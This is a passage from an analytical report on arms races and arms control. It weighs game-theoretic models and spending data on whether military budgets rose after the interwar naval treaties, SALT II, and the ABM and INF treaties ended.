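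In this game, leaving the treaty ends cooperation and both sides start arming immediately, even if neither has become more hostile. But cooperation depends more on the states' behaviour than on the legal text, so two governments that keep holding back after their treaty expires are still cooperating, as long as each expects the other to continue.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objected that the states in Richardson's model make no choices, and that weapons in the prisoner's dilemma neither accumulate nor get used. In his own model, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. Two equally matched states generally build until neither could win a war by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms to win, they stop at three units each, because four against three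 is not enough. If defence is stronger and an attacker needs three times as many, they stop at one each.

In Fearon's model, states stop building at a higher level of arms when each can build more before its rival notices. If a state in the example could build two units unseen, each side would stop at five units instead of three. A treaty exit that ends inspections could therefore cause a build-up without any change in what either government wants, but the build-up would eventually stop. The model also allows for a worse outcome, in which the states fight at the outset because the build-up would cost too much.

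Some caps may be too low to last. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) argues that states can save money by limiting arms, but that if the limit is too low, war becomes the better option for at least one of them. Spending on deterrence also makes the existing peace less attractive, which in turn affects how much deterrence each side needs. When a treaty with too low a cap collapses, spending rises because the states could not have kept to the limit.

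### When the rival really is aggressive

Richardson's equations can produce a build-up even if neither state wants anything the other has. So can the security dilemma, which Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* traces to the lack of any authority above states. In Fearon's 2011 model, by contrast, states build up only if each would gain enough from conquering the other. A state may therefore arm because its rival would take something from it if it could.

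A build-up gives a rival some evidence about whether it faces an aggressive state. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that even a rational, unbiased government should become more fearful when its rival builds up arms. A peaceful state can reassure its rival by not building, and weak states and those for which a race would be very costly are most likely to do this. This restraint has to carry some military risk, because an aggressive state would readily copy restraint that carried none. By that logic, if a state would otherwise spend 50, keeping to a cap of 40 reassures its rival, but keeping to a cap of 60 provides almost no evidence of its intentions.

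Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, modelled the hawkish view of arms races. In the model, a race starts when two states have a real dispute and are unsure whether one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. Racing helps to settle that question, so it may make war less likely. The model also supports the common complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when states most need it. If the model is right, the dispute both ends the treaty and raises spending, so governments could not have avoided the extra spending just by staying in the treaty.

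A state's intentions are hard to infer from how much it arms. In Fearon's model, when a state that wants only security faces one that wants territory, the security-seeking state arms more on average. It needs weapons to avoid being attacked, while the other state has no use for a large army unless it can gain a military advantage.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether arming is the best way for a state to protect itself in the situation it faces. If it is, the build-up is justified even if it provokes the rival or a war follows. If a government arms more than its situation calls for, the race leaves it less secure and makes war needlessly likely. Governments have difficulty knowing which kind of rival they face. According to Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but a government facing an insecure one has to take the security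 dilemma into account. A spending rise after a treaty exit could therefore be a sensible response to a greedy rival but a damaging mistake with an insecure one.

### How action-reaction has fared in tests

Richardson tested his equations on the spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending grew roughly exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which he took as support. As Smith explains, the same growth could have come from arms industries pressing for contracts inside each country, or from both sides arming against someone else. This is again the problem of common causes, which better mathematics does not solve.

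Later researchers rewrote the equations in yearly steps and estimated how much a country's spending changes with its rival's, after allowing for its own spending the year before. A clearly positive figure would be evidence of a reaction. The results vary a good deal with the exchange rate, the number of years of delay, and whether the researcher uses spending, military burden or numbers of weapons. Smith warns that researchers can therefore keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed. A failure to find a reaction is not decisive either, since the measurements may be wrong.

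According to Smith, most reviews find only limited evidence of stable reactions between pairs of countries over time. The evidence is strongest for India and Pakistan, whose military spending in constant dollars fitted a Richardson process fairly well from 1962 to 1997. The relationship then broke down at about the time both went nuclear. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) adds that even this race disappears in an alternative analysis by Oren, which is based on the level of hostility between the two countries. It describes the evidence for the American–Soviet race as ambiguous.

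Greece and Turkey, neighbours with a long-standing quarrel, are another possible case. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some long-run link between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's equations predict.

Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude from theory and evidence that how strongly countries react to a rival's arming is unlikely to stay constant. They also argue that researchers cannot study two countries in isolation from the wider strategic setting, although studies that pool many countries may still give a useful average. Both points make it harder to forecast the effects of a treaty exit, because a reaction measured before the exit may not hold after it.

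Binding caps also hide how strongly states react to each other. While a treaty holds two states at 40, neither changes its spending when the other wants to build more, so a statistical test would find no reaction in those years even if a were 0.3 or 0.6. Weak results from periods of effective arms control are therefore little evidence that states won't react to each other once the limits are removed.

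### The sceptics and the replies

Some strategists think the idea of an arms race is misleading. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, called it mainly a metaphor and cited the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who thought the term misled as much as it informed about the superpowers. Gray pointed out that Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans and had much momentum of their own. He thought that political hostility drove the rivalry and that each side then armed in its own way.

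Gray partly accepted the action-reaction model. He agreed that a large shift in the American defence budget would eventually affect Soviet spending, and that Soviet forces tried to find tactical answers to particular American weapons. But he denied that one major programme provoked another. On that view, a rival's budget should change little if a state leaves a treaty and then builds a single new missile, but might change a lot if the state rearms broadly.

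In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) goes further and argues that political aims and domestic decision-making drive other countries' build-ups, and that American restraint does not stop them. Her earliest example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. British critics said their own country's battleship programme had caused Germany's, but Dodge says Germany was pursuing its own ambitions and used talks to gain time.

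Dodge's main Cold War example is the ABM Treaty. Its supporters expected limits on missile defence to remove the need for more offensive missiles, but the Soviet Union greatly increased its strategic warheads. She cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, who said the treaty freed Moscow to spend more on intercontinental missiles. After the Cold War, the United States cut its nuclear weapons in Europe by 97 per cent from their 1970s peak, but Russia did not match these cuts. Dodge attributes the slowdown in Russia's nuclear programme in those years to a lack of money.

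These cases are strong evidence against the belief that restraint by one side reliably produces restraint by the other. They are also evidence against the simplest form of Richardson's model, in which a cut slows the rival's growth in arms just as an increase speeds it up. But the model also allows for a state with a large grievance (g), which will keep arming for some time whatever its rival does. Evidence that g is large does not show that the state's response to its rival's arms (a) is zero.

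Dodge's examples are also consistent with states reacting to their rivals' weapons. She quotes Admiral Tirpitz, who built up the German navy, as wanting a fleet strong enough that even an enemy that defeated it would be dangerously weakened. Such a fleet has to be bigger if the enemy's is bigger. Smith recalls that Britain aimed to match the next two largest navies combined. In the 1970s, after the first SALT agreement, the United States added thousands of warheads, as did the Soviet Union. Dodge describes the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty as a response to Russian missiles.

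Defenders of arms control also dispute that political relations decide everything. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* gives their argument that negotiations can correct exaggerated ideas of an enemy and so change the relationship. In Richardson's model, a treaty might lower the grievance term g while it lasts, and leaving it might raise g again. Dodge replies that arms control succeeds only after relations have improved. Her best evidence is how quickly Washington and Moscow reached agreements once the Cold War was over. That sequence fits her view well, but Russia could not have afforded an arms race at the time anyway.

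## Did spending rise when the naval treaties of the 1930s and SALT II ended?

One of the largest arms build-ups in history followed the end of the interwar naval treaties in December 1936, but American defence budgets shrank after Washington abandoned SALT II's limits in 1986. Both trends began before the limits ended, so the timing does not show that ending the limits caused them.

### The limits of 1922 and 1930

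The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which were the most expensive weapons of the time. For every 5 tons that the United States or Britain could have, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and navies generally had to wait until a ship was 20 years old before replacing it. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but it did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on such a limit.

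The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set ceilings for these smaller ships and extended a pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Tameichi Hara, a Japanese destroyer captain whose memoir appears in Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016), recalled that the treaty allowed Japan 62 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Japanese naval officers had insisted on at least 70 per cent, and the result infuriated them.

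The Japanese navy's Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of talks on a successor on 15 January 1936, and the Washington and London treaties expired at the end of that year. American and British leaders took the walkout calmly, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, because they were convinced they could beat Japan in an arms race.

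The Fleet Faction's ambitions are an example of a common cause, because they pushed Japan to leave the treaties and would also have pushed it to spend more on ships. Even so, the treaty limits could have held spending down while Japan observed them.

### Naval spending before and after 1936

*Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure* (O'Neil, 2003) provides the most useful figures for both countries' military spending, adjusted for inflation. It separates Japan's spending on navy equipment from its spending on army equipment, including aircraft in each case, but gives only total military spending for the United States. The Japanese figures are rough because officials kept much of the spending secret and many records did not survive the war.

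| Year | Japan: naval equipment (million yen, 1934–36 prices) | Japan: army equipment (million yen, 1934–36 prices) | United States: all defence (million dollars, 1937 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 151 | 25 | 845 |
| 1932 | 215 | 82 | 872 |
| 1934 | 275 | 67 | 729 |
| 1935 | 330 | 78 | 913 |
| 1936 | 312 | 96 | 1,127 |
| 1937 | 353 | 662 | 1,122 |
| 1938 | 490 | 1,445 | 1,177 |
| 1939 | 743 | 1,460 | 1,300 |

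Japan's spending on naval equipment more than doubled between 1930 and 1935, while the treaties still applied. In 1937, the first year without limits, it grew by 13 per cent, about the average rate since 1930. It then grew by 39 per cent in 1938 and 52 per cent in 1939. If spending had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 450 million yen in 1939 instead of 743 million.

The end of the limits could explain some of that gap of roughly 290 million yen, but so could the full-scale war that Japan began in China in July 1937. The growing yearly increases are not enough to tell whether this was a self-feeding spiral or the effect of the war.

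Naval equipment was also a minor part of Japan's surge, accounting for 18 per cent of the increase in total military spending between 1936 and 1939. Army equipment, which no treaty limited, accounted for 57 per cent, and spending on it rose almost sevenfold in 1937 alone. Even if the end of the naval limits caused the whole increase in spending on naval equipment, it would leave most of Japan's rearmament unexplained.

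American defence spending rose by 55 per cent between 1934 and 1936, before the treaties expired. Part of that rise was a recovery from an unusually low 1934, but spending in 1936 was still 29 per cent higher than in 1932. It stayed flat in 1937 and had grown by only 15 per cent by 1939, then surged by 81 per cent in 1940, the year France fell. Some earlier decisions to buy equipment may not show up in these totals until years later, because O'Neil counts American equipment when the manufacturer delivered it. A battleship ordered in 1938 would not appear until the 1940s.

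Britain increased its navy's allotment from £50.2 million in 1932 to £64.9 million in 1935, according to The Naval Review's *Depression and Recession*. The increase then became steeper, and by early 1938 naval officials were forecasting £105 million for 1937 and about £152 million for 1939, without adjustment for inflation. Of the three navies, Britain's comes closest to showing a surge after the treaties ended, but the government had planned much of the increase earlier. In November 1935, ministers approved a programme that provided for seven capital ships to be started between 1937 and 1939, four aircraft carriers by 1942, and five cruisers a year, according to *Naval Programmes of New Construction*, an appendix to a history of British war production.

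### Rearmament before the treaties expired

The United States began its naval build-up before Japan gave notice. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorised enough ships to bring the navy up to the treaty limits. The navy was well below those limits, so the overall ceilings were not constraining it. They may even have encouraged spending, because supporters of a larger navy could point to an internationally agreed size that the country had not reached.

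The effect was visible in American shipyards three years later. In July 1937 the United Press Association reported US Navy Department figures showing 96 British and 87 American warships under construction. The figures for Japan included two aircraft carriers, 14 destroyers and three submarines, but no battleships. Japan's existing fleet had about 69 per cent of the tonnage of the American fleet and 61 per cent of the British. Seven months after the treaties expired, Britain and the United States, which had wanted to keep the limits, were building far more ships than Japan appeared to be. Japan was hiding its battleship plans, so the figures understate what it intended to build.

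Japan's build-up also began before the naval treaties ended. The historian Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, argues that the gold standard was the most important check on arms build-ups in the 1920s. A country whose currency was tied to gold had to keep its budget and foreign payments under control, which made heavy military spending difficult. Japan returned to the gold standard in January 1930, a few months before it signed the London treaty. It left in December 1931, shortly after its army began seizing Manchuria. Spending on naval equipment rose by 34 per cent the next year, although the naval limits had not changed.

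European governments were responding to threats that had little to do with Japan's naval ambitions. Maiolo dates the start of a spiralling arms race among the great powers to 1936, by which time Britain and France had begun rearming in response to Germany's actions and Italy's war in Ethiopia. According to League of Nations figures he reports, world military spending tripled between 1933 and 1936. Germany was then spending 11 per cent of its national income on its military, and Soviet defence spending rose by 340 per cent between 1932 and 1937. Neither country was a party to the 1922 Washington treaty or the 1930 London treaty.

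### Larger ships and larger guns

The end of the treaties had its clearest effect on battleship design. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons and 18.1-inch guns, compared with the old limits of 35,000 tons and 16 inches. Japanese naval staff had started planning such ships in 1934, before their government gave notice that it would leave the treaties, and the desire for them was probably one reason it left. But Japan could not have built them legally under the treaties, and so large a violation would have been hard to hide for long.

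In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty, which kept the battleship limit of 35,000 tons and reduced the maximum gun size to 14 inches. The treaty allowed 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States fitted the larger guns to the battleships it was about to build. In 1938, after Japan declined to say whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons, the three governments raised their limit to 45,000 tons. The United States used the extra tonnage for its *Iowa* class.

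The changes in American designs are good evidence of action-reaction, since they came after Japan refused the limits and affected the features that the limits had covered. The Americans were also responding to uncertainty, because they did not know how large the *Yamato* was.

The end of the treaties is a weaker explanation for the number of new battleships. The pause in construction was already due to finish at the end of 1936, and many existing ships were old enough to replace. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to, and designed both to the 35,000-ton limit. If Japan had stayed in the treaties, the powers might have agreed to another pause, but they might equally have replaced their old ships within the limits.

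The United States moved beyond the treaty totals in May 1938, when Congress authorised a 20 per cent increase in the navy and $1.09 billion to pay for it. The treaties would have prevented an expansion on that scale, but they had expired 17 months earlier. The new law was largely a response to Japan's invasion of China, which had begun ten months before, so the war explains the expansion better than the end of the treaties does.

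### SALT II and the Reagan build-up

The Senate never approved SALT II, the 1979 agreement that capped long-range missile launchers and bombers. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Jimmy Carter said in 1980 that the United States would observe the limits if the Soviet Union did, and Ronald Reagan made a similar promise in May 1982. The United States broadly kept to the limits during its largest peacetime increase in military spending to that point.

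The Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024) gives yearly budget authority (what Congress appropriates) and outlays (what the government pays out), adjusted for inflation. American fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 1986 started in October 1985.

| Fiscal year | Department's budget authority (billion 2025 dollars) | Funding for strategic forces (billion 2025 dollars) | National defence outlays (billion 2017 dollars) |
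|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 545 | 40 | 403 |
| 1982 | 671 | 46 | 461 |
| 1984 | 747 | 71 | 512 |
| 1985 | 799 | 69 | 548 |
| 1986 | 768 | 63 | 580 |
| 1987 | 744 | 57 | 589 |
| 1988 | 729 | 50 | 592 |
| 1989 | 721 | 51 | 596 |
| 1990 | 706 | 43 | 568 |

US defence budget authority rose by 46 per cent between 1980 and 1985, and outlays by 44 per cent between 1980 and 1986. Some estimates exceed 50 per cent, partly because analysts have used different price indices. The increase is usually associated with Reagan, who took office in January 1981, but the Cato Institute's *More Defense Spending, Smaller Forces* dates its start to 1979. By then Carter had promised higher defence spending, partly to win Senate votes for SALT II.

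Funding for strategic forces, the category that includes the weapons SALT II limited, rose by 78 per cent between 1980 and 1984. The treaty allowed this because it mainly limited the number of weapons, and a new bomber or submarine can cost far more than the one it replaces. But strategic forces accounted for only about 13 per cent of the growth in the Defense Department's funding between 1980 and 1985. About half came from conventional forces, such as army divisions, surface ships and fighter aircraft, which SALT II did not cover.

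Reagan dropped the SALT II limits on 27 May 1986. In his *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1986), he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a forbidden new missile, the SS-25, and of encrypting data from missile tests. He also argued that the treaty had permitted a build-up. Soviet ballistic missiles carried about 7,000 warheads when it was signed and more than 9,000 by 1986. This was possible because the treaty limited launchers and did not directly limit the total number of warheads.

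The United States stayed just within the SALT II limits for a few more months because it was about to retire two old Poseidon submarines. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the relevant ceiling was 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles. An internal memo from that spring, which the State Department later published, described a tentative decision to exceed this ceiling in November. The United States did so by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52, its 131st, without retiring another weapon to offset it.

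When he presented the decision, Reagan said he did not expect "any appreciable numerical growth" in American strategic offensive forces. He retired the two submarines because refuelling them was not worth the cost, and he sped up a new cruise missile program but did not increase the total order at that time. He did ask Congress to support 100 Peacekeeper missiles, but the United States never deployed more than 50.

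### Why American defence budgets fell

Budget authority fell by 3.8 per cent in fiscal 1986, which began almost eight months before Reagan announced that the United States would drop SALT II. Funding for strategic forces had peaked two years earlier. Dropping the treaty therefore cannot have caused the downturn.

The federal deficit was at first the main cause of the real-terms fall in US defence funding. In March 1985 the Congressional Budget Office published *Illustrative Examples That Achieve Zero Real Growth in 1986 Defense Budget Authority* (Mayer 1985), a set of options for stopping real growth in the next year's defence budget, prepared for the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. Later that year Congress passed a deficit-control law that imposed automatic cuts, and the Department of Defense had to show its figures before and after those cuts in *National Defense Budget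 Estimates FY 1987* (1986). Thomas and Hall, analysts at the Congressional Budget Office, later noted that Congress had been reducing total defence funding in real terms since 1985.

Better relations with Moscow probably helped keep budgets falling, but they explain less convincingly why the fall began. Air Force Magazine (2014) describes the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as a willing partner for Reagan on arms control after 1985. But in May 1986 Reagan was still complaining that the Soviet Union had not followed up on commitments from his first summit with Gorbachev, and the two leaders did not sign the INF Treaty until December 1987.

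American outlays kept rising until 1989, even though budget authority had been falling since 1986, because the government was still paying for weapons that Congress had approved earlier. Outlays rose by 3 per cent in the three years after the United States dropped SALT II, but that increase mostly reflects decisions made while the country was still observing the limits.

Funding for strategic forces fell by 21 per cent between 1986 and 1988, while the US Defense Department's total budget authority fell by only 5 per cent. If the end of SALT II had led to much new spending, it should have appeared in the funding for strategic forces. The fall does not prove that dropping the limits had no effect, since spending might have fallen faster if they had stayed in place.

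The Soviet response is harder to determine because Soviet military budgets were secret, so spending figures cannot show whether the American decision affected Soviet spending. In 1985, when Reagan was still observing the limits, officials feared that Moscow could build more weapons than the United States in the short term, because its missile factories were already running and it had no Congress to persuade (the Los Angeles Times' *REAGAN*).

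### Comparing 1936 and 1986

The two cases differ most in what governments wanted to build after the limits ended. Japan wanted battleships that the treaties prohibited and was willing to pay for them, and its rivals could afford to respond. In 1986 the United States had no comparable weapon that it wanted to build and SALT II prohibited, and Congress was already cutting the defence budget. This suggests that ending a limit affects spending most when the limit was blocking a particular weapon that a government wants and can pay for.

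Two cases are not enough to establish a general rule. Japan left a ratified treaty among five naval powers and went to war within a year of its expiry, while the United States dropped an unratified agreement with one rival in peacetime. Any of these differences could help explain why spending moved in opposite directions. The two cases can disprove only absolute claims, such as that spending always rises when limits end or that it cannot surge while they last. Estimating how often spending rises and by how much requires many more cases, such as those in Vally Koubi's long-run data, which a later section covers.

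## What happened to missile programmes after the United States left the ABM and INF treaties?

Congress raised missile-defence spending by more than 60 per cent for the fiscal year in which the United States announced it was leaving the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush had asked for the money more than five months before he gave notice. After the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, both countries fielded missiles that the treaty had banned, but Russia had apparently started doing so while the treaty was still in force.

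### What the ABM Treaty blocked

The United States spent billions of dollars on missile defence while the ABM Treaty was in force. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, Congress appropriated between $2.9 billion and $4.1 billion in every fiscal year from 1987 to 1993, much of it for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021) notes that the treaty also allowed the United States to deploy a small defence of up to 100 interceptors around missile silos in North Dakota.

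The ABM Treaty prohibited a defence of the whole country and restricted tests, for example by barring ships' radars from tracking long-range missiles. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed three tracking tests that would have broken the treaty, according to press reports cited in Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*. The treaty therefore limited what the Pentagon could test, whatever its effect on the budget.

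American demand for a missile shield predated the Bush administration. In 1999 Congress passed a law committing the country to deploy a limited national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Bill Clinton tried to persuade Russia to amend the ABM Treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. Bush wanted a more extensive system, with weapons on land, at sea, in the air and perhaps in space.

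Bush's reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty had little to do with Russia. In remarks reprinted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, he said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". He described relations with Moscow as much more hopeful and promised to cut American nuclear warheads.

### Missile-defence budgets from 1998 to 2008

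The agency's figures, in billions of dollars and not adjusted for inflation, show one large step.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriated by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 1999 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2001 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2002 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 2003 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 2004 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 2005 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 2006 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 2008 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

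The $3 billion increase between 2001 and 2002 was about two-thirds of the total rise to the 2007 peak. It came from a budget request that the Pentagon unveiled on 27 June 2001, before the September attacks and the notice of withdrawal in December. According to Boese's *Pentagon Seeks Missile Defense Budget Increase, Reorganization*, the request contained no money for deploying defences. Nearly all of it was for research and development.

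The first budget request after the notice, in February 2002, was flat. Kile puts it at $7.76 billion, against $7.78 billion appropriated for the year before. (The agency's own table has a lower request for 2003, apparently because it leaves out some programmes that the armed services ran.)

Annual missile defence funding grew by about a fifth between 2002 and 2007, partly because of inflation. The overall defence budget grew much faster because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Missile defence funding also fell short of the Pentagon's August 2002 projection that it would need $11.1 billion by fiscal 2007, which was reported in Government Executive's *Full Speed Ahead on Missile Defense* (2002). CSIS's *MDA and the Color of Money* records that the growth planned in later years did not happen either, and in 2016 the Missile Defense Agency received $8.3 billion. In terms of Richardson's model,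 this looks like a one-time release rather than a self-feeding spiral.

From 2002 to 2016 Congress appropriated about $124 billion, some $52 billion more than if it had kept funding at the 2001 level. Keeping the budget at its 2002 level for all fifteen years would have produced $45 billion of that extra money. Most of the extra money therefore came from maintaining the 2002 increase.

The timing does not entirely rule out the treaty exit as a cause, though. In July 2001 the administration said that its programme would conflict with the treaty "in months, not years". It was already planning to leave when it asked for the money, and might have asked for less if it had expected to stay.

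The 2002 missile-defence budget gives some idea of how much depended on leaving the ABM treaty. About a quarter of the money, $1.9 billion, went to Patriot and other defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. Another $600 million was for shooting down missiles just after launch, mostly with air-, sea- and space-based weapons, which the treaty barred the United States from developing or testing. The largest part, $3.8 billion, was for intercepting warheads in space. The treaty allowed some of this work but prohibited the rest, including interceptors on ships and a working site in Alaska.

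Acton argues that the United States did not need to leave the ABM Treaty, because by 2021 it had deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, in Alaska and California. The treaty allowed 100 in North Dakota, which he thinks would have worked about as well. Supporters of leaving wanted several layers of defence because they considered a single ground-based layer fragile, but the United States never built most of those layers. Acton therefore has the stronger argument on the number of interceptors.

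### The effect of September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which came between the budget request and the withdrawal, changed what Congress was willing to approve. On 7 September the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 13 to 12 to move $1.3 billion of the missile-defence request to other programmes. It also barred spending on activities that would break the treaty unless the president certified them and Congress then approved them. According to Boese's *Democrats Withdraw Missile Defense Restrictions*, the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, intended this rule to apply even if the United States withdrew.

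Levin dropped the restriction eight days after the attacks, and two days later he co-sponsored an amendment that restored the money. House Democrats, who had planned to cut $918 million, settled for cutting $400 million.

If the Senate committee's cut had become law, missile defence would have received about $7 billion in 2002 instead of $7.8 billion. By that estimate, the attacks account for roughly a quarter of the $3 billion increase, and the committee had been prepared to approve the rest before they happened. The estimate is rough because the two chambers would still have had to agree on a figure, and the final law let the president spend up to $1.3 billion of the money on fighting terrorism instead.

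The attacks probably mattered more in later years. Kile observes that public support for much higher defence spending removed the budget constraint that critics had hoped would delay the programme. The attacks also made it politically easier for Bush to leave the treaty. From 2003 onwards, the exit's effect on the budget cannot be separated from that of the attacks.

Missile-defence spending did eventually surge again. The administration requested $52.8 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US seeks 32% boost for missile defence budget*, although this covers many more programmes than the agency's table. Part of the money is for Golden Dome, a planned national shield of the kind the ABM Treaty prohibited. Leaving the treaty made such a shield legal, but more than two decades passed before anyone proposed spending on this scale.

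### Russia's answer, sixteen years later

Vladimir Putin's first response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was mild. He called it a mistake but said it "does not threaten Russia's national security", because Russia could already penetrate missile defences (Putin 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*). He proposed that both countries cut their nuclear warheads.

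In March 2018 Putin announced a set of new strategic weapons and presented them as Russia's response to the withdrawal and to the American defences that followed. Arms Control Today's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* lists five:

- Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile with multiple warheads
- Avangard, a glider that separates from a ballistic missile and manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound
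- Kinzhal, a very fast missile launched from aircraft
- a nuclear-powered cruise missile, later named Burevestnik
- a nuclear-powered underwater drone, later named Poseidon

*Russia's Current Nuclear Modernization and Arms Control* (Podvig, 2018) gives the best account of why Russia built them, and it partly supports Putin's claim. Podvig finds that a primary reason Russia approved almost every new research and development project after 2002 was the project's ability to defeat American missile defences. Supporters of Sarmat argued that it could carry more warheads and decoys than the smaller missiles Russia was already building, and could reach the United States over the southern hemisphere, away from the main defences. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the American system could threaten Russia's deterrent. According to The Moscow Times (2020), Moscow feared a future breakthrough in missile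 defence. Without a treaty, Russian planners had no guarantee that the American system would stay small.

Avangard is the best test of the claim because its history is the longest. According to Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, the Soviet government ordered the glider in February 1987 in response to SDI, the American missile-defence research programme, and tests took place in 1991–92, 2001 and 2004. The project therefore began while the ABM Treaty was in force, although Acton treats its first flight, which he dates to about 2004, as evidence that the American exit two years earlier had prompted it.

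The project stopped when the Soviet Union broke up. CSIS reports that the manufacturer, NPO Mashinostroyenia, revived it in the mid-1990s, while Podvig dates the revival to the 2000s. Podvig describes the 2004 flight as an apparent attempt by the company to win government support, which it then received. This fits the pattern of a programme that existed before the American withdrawal. The withdrawal strengthened the company's case for government support.

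Even then, progress was slow. The Jamestown Foundation's *Complexities and Challenges of Russia's Avangard Hypersonic Glide Reentry Vehicle* dates the first mention of the renewed project in documents to 2007 or 2009, and a new series of flight tests began only in 2011. A connection is still possible, since new missiles often take more than a decade to develop, but the delay left time for other causes. *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* (Starchak, 2026) adds a second motive, Russia's inability to match American long-range conventional missiles. No arms-control treaty had limited those missiles, so the end of a treaty did not make them possible.

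Russia would have built some of these weapons, or similar ones, anyway. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that was reaching the end of its service life. Russia had settled the main lines of its nuclear modernisation in the late 1990s, aiming for rough equality with the United States and enough work to keep its missile and submarine factories open. When the American withdrawal took effect, Dvorkin, a retired major general, said in remarks carried in Interfax's *Russia capable of maintaining nuclear balance with U.S* that it was not a landmark, because both countries had already settled their plans in the expectation that the treaty would end. Those plans therefore cannot be used to infer what Russia would have done if the treaty had survived.

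Burevestnik and Poseidon are the hardest of the five to explain without American missile defence, since ordinary ballistic missiles do the same job more simply. Putin said both passed tests in October 2025, more than twenty-three years after the ABM Treaty ended. Starchak thinks they put little pressure on the Russian budget because Russia plans so few of them. By 2018 Russia had also stopped work on a rail-mobile missile and the RS-26 Rubezh, which freed resources for newer projects. The end of the treaty therefore seems to have influenced which weapons Russia bought more than how much it spent.

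The end of START I had a much quicker effect. The treaty, which expired in December 2009, had restricted multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2010 Russia began deploying a multiple-warhead version of a missile already in service. Russia had this version ready, so the end of the limit was enough to prompt the move without any new American deployment.

American missile defence also matters to China, although China never belonged to the ABM Treaty. The treaty had limited American defences against every country's missiles, and China, with a smaller arsenal than Russia, had more reason to worry when the limit disappeared. Acton attributes several Chinese projects to American missile defence, including multiple warheads and two tests in 2021 of an orbital weapon that could release a glider.

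### The missile that came before the INF exit

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but did not restrict the same missiles on ships or aircraft. The United States could therefore keep Tomahawk cruise missiles on its submarines but could not launch them from trucks.

This suited the United States better than Russia, which expects to fight near its own borders and relies more on land-based missiles. As early as 2007, Russia said it wanted to leave the treaty, according to The National Interest's *RIP INF Treaty* (2018). It began testing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in 2008 and reportedly deployed two battalions in 2015. Washington estimated that the missile could fly well beyond 500 kilometres, which Moscow denied.

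Russia accused the United States in turn, chiefly over American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland, whose launchers resembled those that fire Tomahawks from ships. Arbatov thought inspections could have settled both complaints, for instance by checking the length of the Russian missile's launch tubes and the contents of the American launchers. He blamed politics for the failure to try inspections.

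If the American estimate was right, the INF Treaty had stopped limiting Russia several years before the United States left, so the exit cannot have caused Russia to develop the 9M729. It could still have affected how many of the missiles Russia built, since a secret violation has to stay fairly small.

The other American reason for leaving the INF treaty was China, which was not a party to it. The White House said that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles in the range the treaty banned (Burrows, 2025, *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*).

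### American missiles since 2019

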